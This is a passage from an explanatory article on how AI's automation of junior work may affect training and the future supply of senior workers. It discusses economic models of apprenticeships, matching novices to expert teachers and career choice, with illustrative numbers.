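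Employers could find many of the additional seniors by promoting people sooner. Garicano (2025) points out in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* that promotions of existing staff rose at the American firms that adopted AI in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, while junior hiring slowed. If the industry in the example promoted people after seven years, it would have 21 year-groups of seniors instead of 20, or 840 people. Senior employment would rise by 5 percent without more people being trained, but the newest seniors would have a year less experience.

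### Why a firm may cut training anyway

A firm that expects a shortage of seniors in eight years may still cut junior hiring, because the people it trains can leave. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills, which are just as useful to a rival. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* asks why Goldman Sachs would spend millions training analysts whom JPMorgan could later hire. Ide cites evidence of this risk from Emanuel and colleagues, who found that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code and were more likely to be hired away by other companies.

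Firms have traditionally paid for training juniors with the revenue from the juniors' own work. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI takes over 600 of those hours a year and clients stop paying for them, then at $500 an hour the firm loses $300,000 per associate, while the partners still have to spend as much time teaching her.

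*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this exchange. As Kellogg Insight (2026) explains, the model assumes that an apprentice has no money to pay for training and cannot simply promise to pay later. She works in return for training instead, and the firm stretches out the training to get more of her work. AI lowers the firm's profit by reducing the value of the apprentice's simple work, but it may also raise profit by making fully trained people more productive.

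The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse.

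A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Let *X* be the yearly value of a trained worker's output and *r* the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less people value money they receive later. An apprentice who already knows most of the trade would do better to leave at once, so the firm has to hold some knowledge back until the end. This means that the value of her output can grow only at the rate *r*, reaching *X* after *T* years. If the firm keeps everything she produces, its profit, valued at the start, is

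profit = *T* × *X* × *e*^(−*rT*)

Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the apprentice has to start at a lower level. Profit is highest when *T* is 1/*r*, and her first year's output is then worth about *X*/*e*. AI competes with her only if it can do work of that value. The firm must then teach her up to AI's level before her work is worth anything, which leaves it less knowledge to exchange for her labor.

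With invented values and a discount rate of 12.5 percent, chosen so that training lasts eight years without AI, the results are:

| Yearly value of work AI can do | Yearly output of a trained worker | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $120,000 | 3.0 | 8.0 | $353,000 |
| $60,000 | $120,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 | $333,000 |
| $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 | $146,000 |
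| $60,000 | $180,000 | 3.0 | 8.0 | $530,000 |

Falling below *e* does little harm at first. In the second row, the firm loses 6 percent of its profit and the apprentice finishes two and a half years sooner, so the industry gets its new seniors earlier. The danger comes when AI can do nearly everything a trained worker can. In the third row, the firm would take on no apprentice if its own training costs were $200,000. In the last row, AI has also made experts more productive, and training is more profitable than before.

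The threat would also shrink if apprentices had another way to pay for training. Loans would partly provide this, as would contracts that require employees to repay some of their training costs if they leave early. Neither helps much if beginners cannot tell in advance whether the training will be good.

### Who teaches the next generation

In Garicano and Rayo's model, the risk is that firms stop training people. In a paper revised in June 2026, Ide shows that future expertise can suffer even if every beginner still finds a job.

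Ide assumes that people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. An expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, but can supervise only a fixed amount of work. Novices want to work for the best experts and will accept low pay to do so. But they cannot borrow, and pay cannot go below zero, so they cannot outbid each other for the best jobs.

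Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each working expert needs five novices. The best 20 experts train all 100 novices. If machines take over the work of one novice per expert, each expert needs only four. The best 20 then train 80 novices, and the other 20 novices go to the next five experts, who previously could not afford to hire anyone. Output rises immediately, because the machines are more productive than the novices they replace and five more experts are working. But a fifth of the novices now learn from worse teachers and will later be worse teachers themselves, which can slow growth for generations.

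AI could reverse this result by saving experts' time. If the best experts could each run one and a half times as many projects, they would each need six novices instead of four, and more novices than before would learn from them. New tasks that need people would help in the same way. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, perhaps because the time savings are still small or because experts' attention is limited. There is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go, though there are anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

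Adopters in the 41-country study are multinationals, which may well offer better training than the average employer. If their affiliates take on fewer juniors and local firms take on more, national statistics could show no loss of junior jobs while the quality of training declines.

### Changes in career choices

Young people also decide which careers to start, and AI can change what those careers pay. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study this in *Immiserizing Automation*, which models an economy where everyone can borrow and wages adjust freely, so there is no poaching problem. People choose between a career in which junior work leads to better-paid senior work and one that needs no experience.

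Automating junior tasks lowers junior pay. It raises senior pay, because firms combine each senior's work with more of the cheaper junior work. With illustrative values in the study's formula, a career that paid $40,000 early and $60,000 later might pay $36,000 and about $64,400. Total pay is slightly higher, but more of it comes late. If people value each later dollar at 50 cents today, the career's value falls from $70,000 to about $68,200. Fewer people choose it, so there are eventually fewer seniors.

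People who are already senior when AI arrives gain most, since they get the higher senior pay without having earned the lower junior pay. Any policy that prevented the long-run loss would therefore leave some workers worse off. The loss occurs only when automation saves firms little. If automation were so cheap that junior pay fell to $10,000, senior pay in the example would rise to about $151,000, and the career would be worth more than before.

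Asriyan and colleagues found some support for this in American data on industrial robots. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce grew older, and pay rose more steeply with age. In the American payroll data, generative AI has not clearly had the same effect on pay.

*On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) examines longer career ladders, such as from financial analyst to financial manager. In the model, young workers choose among occupations that teach different skills, and firms decide how much to automate. Gaur used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how much experience in one occupation helps in another.

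Automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the occupations above it. A likely reason is that employing fewer analysts today leaves fewer people with the skills to be managers later, which makes managers more expensive and gives firms more reason to use software for part of their work. Senior employment could then stop growing because firms would be using software in place of the seniors they didn't train.

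Gaur also finds that young workers soften the effects by changing their plans. If AI lowers the pay of analysts, fewer people start as analysts, and the smaller supply limits the fall in pay. Over time, AI exposure therefore affects relative wages less, and workers with different skills share the gains more evenly.

Both results depend on how much junior experience matters for the senior job and how easily people can change careers. If new managers could learn their work equally well in an occupation that AI had not affected, automating analysts' work would hardly reduce the supply of managers. If management tasks were too difficult or risky to automate, a shortage of managers would raise their pay without leading to much more automation. People who have spent five years as analysts cannot change careers as easily as students can.

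### Reasons the shortage may not come

AI may help juniors learn faster. In the example with 90 junior hires a year, the industry would still get 40 new seniors if 44 percent of juniors became seniors instead of 40 percent. Novices' large gains with AI assistants are encouraging, but they mostly measure how well people work with the assistant. A support agent who sends customers the assistant's suggested answers may solve more cases without understanding more of them.

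The effect of AI may depend on how much people already learn at work. *Automation Learning and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy that can settle into either a high or a low rate of learning. Cheaper automation makes people better off when the rate is high, partly by improving learning, but leads to a lasting loss of skills when it is low.

Firms can also change what juniors do. Goh (2026), in *askST Jobs*, describes early-career learning as moving from routine tasks toward decision-making. An insurer might give a trainee the AI's decisions on 50 claims and ask her to find the three that are wrong. An adjuster would then review her answers. She could see more unusual cases in a month than a clerk used to see in a year.

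There are signs that employers are asking juniors for more senior skills. According to AI Magazine (2026), the junior roles most exposed to AI are seven times as likely as the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills such as leadership. But employers that require these skills don't necessarily teach them, and may expect recruits to have learned them at another company.

Finally, AI may take over senior work before the shortage arrives. In the example, the number of seniors starts falling in year 8, by half a percent of its original level each year. AI would only need to reduce demand for seniors at that rate to prevent a shortage. Employers would then have enough seniors, but juniors who had spent eight years preparing for those jobs would find fewer of them.

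### What the 41-country data can show

The data in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* end in March 2026, too early to show AI causing a shortage of seniors. If training takes eight years, a junior whom a company did not hire in early 2023 would have become a senior in early 2031. Most of the seniors that AI-adopting companies added by 2026 started their careers before ChatGPT existed.

The employment records could still provide early signs if they follow people from job to job. They might show whether adopters promoted their own juniors or recruited seniors from other companies, and whether people became senior after fewer years. They might also show whether beginners who would once have joined a multinational now start at smaller firms, as in Ide's model. The abstract reports none of these results.

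A longer version of the same study might also miss the shortage, because it compares adopters' affiliates with controls that recruit from the same pool. If experienced adjusters became scarce throughout São Paulo in 2032, both groups would struggle to find them, and senior employment could fall at both without changing the difference between them.
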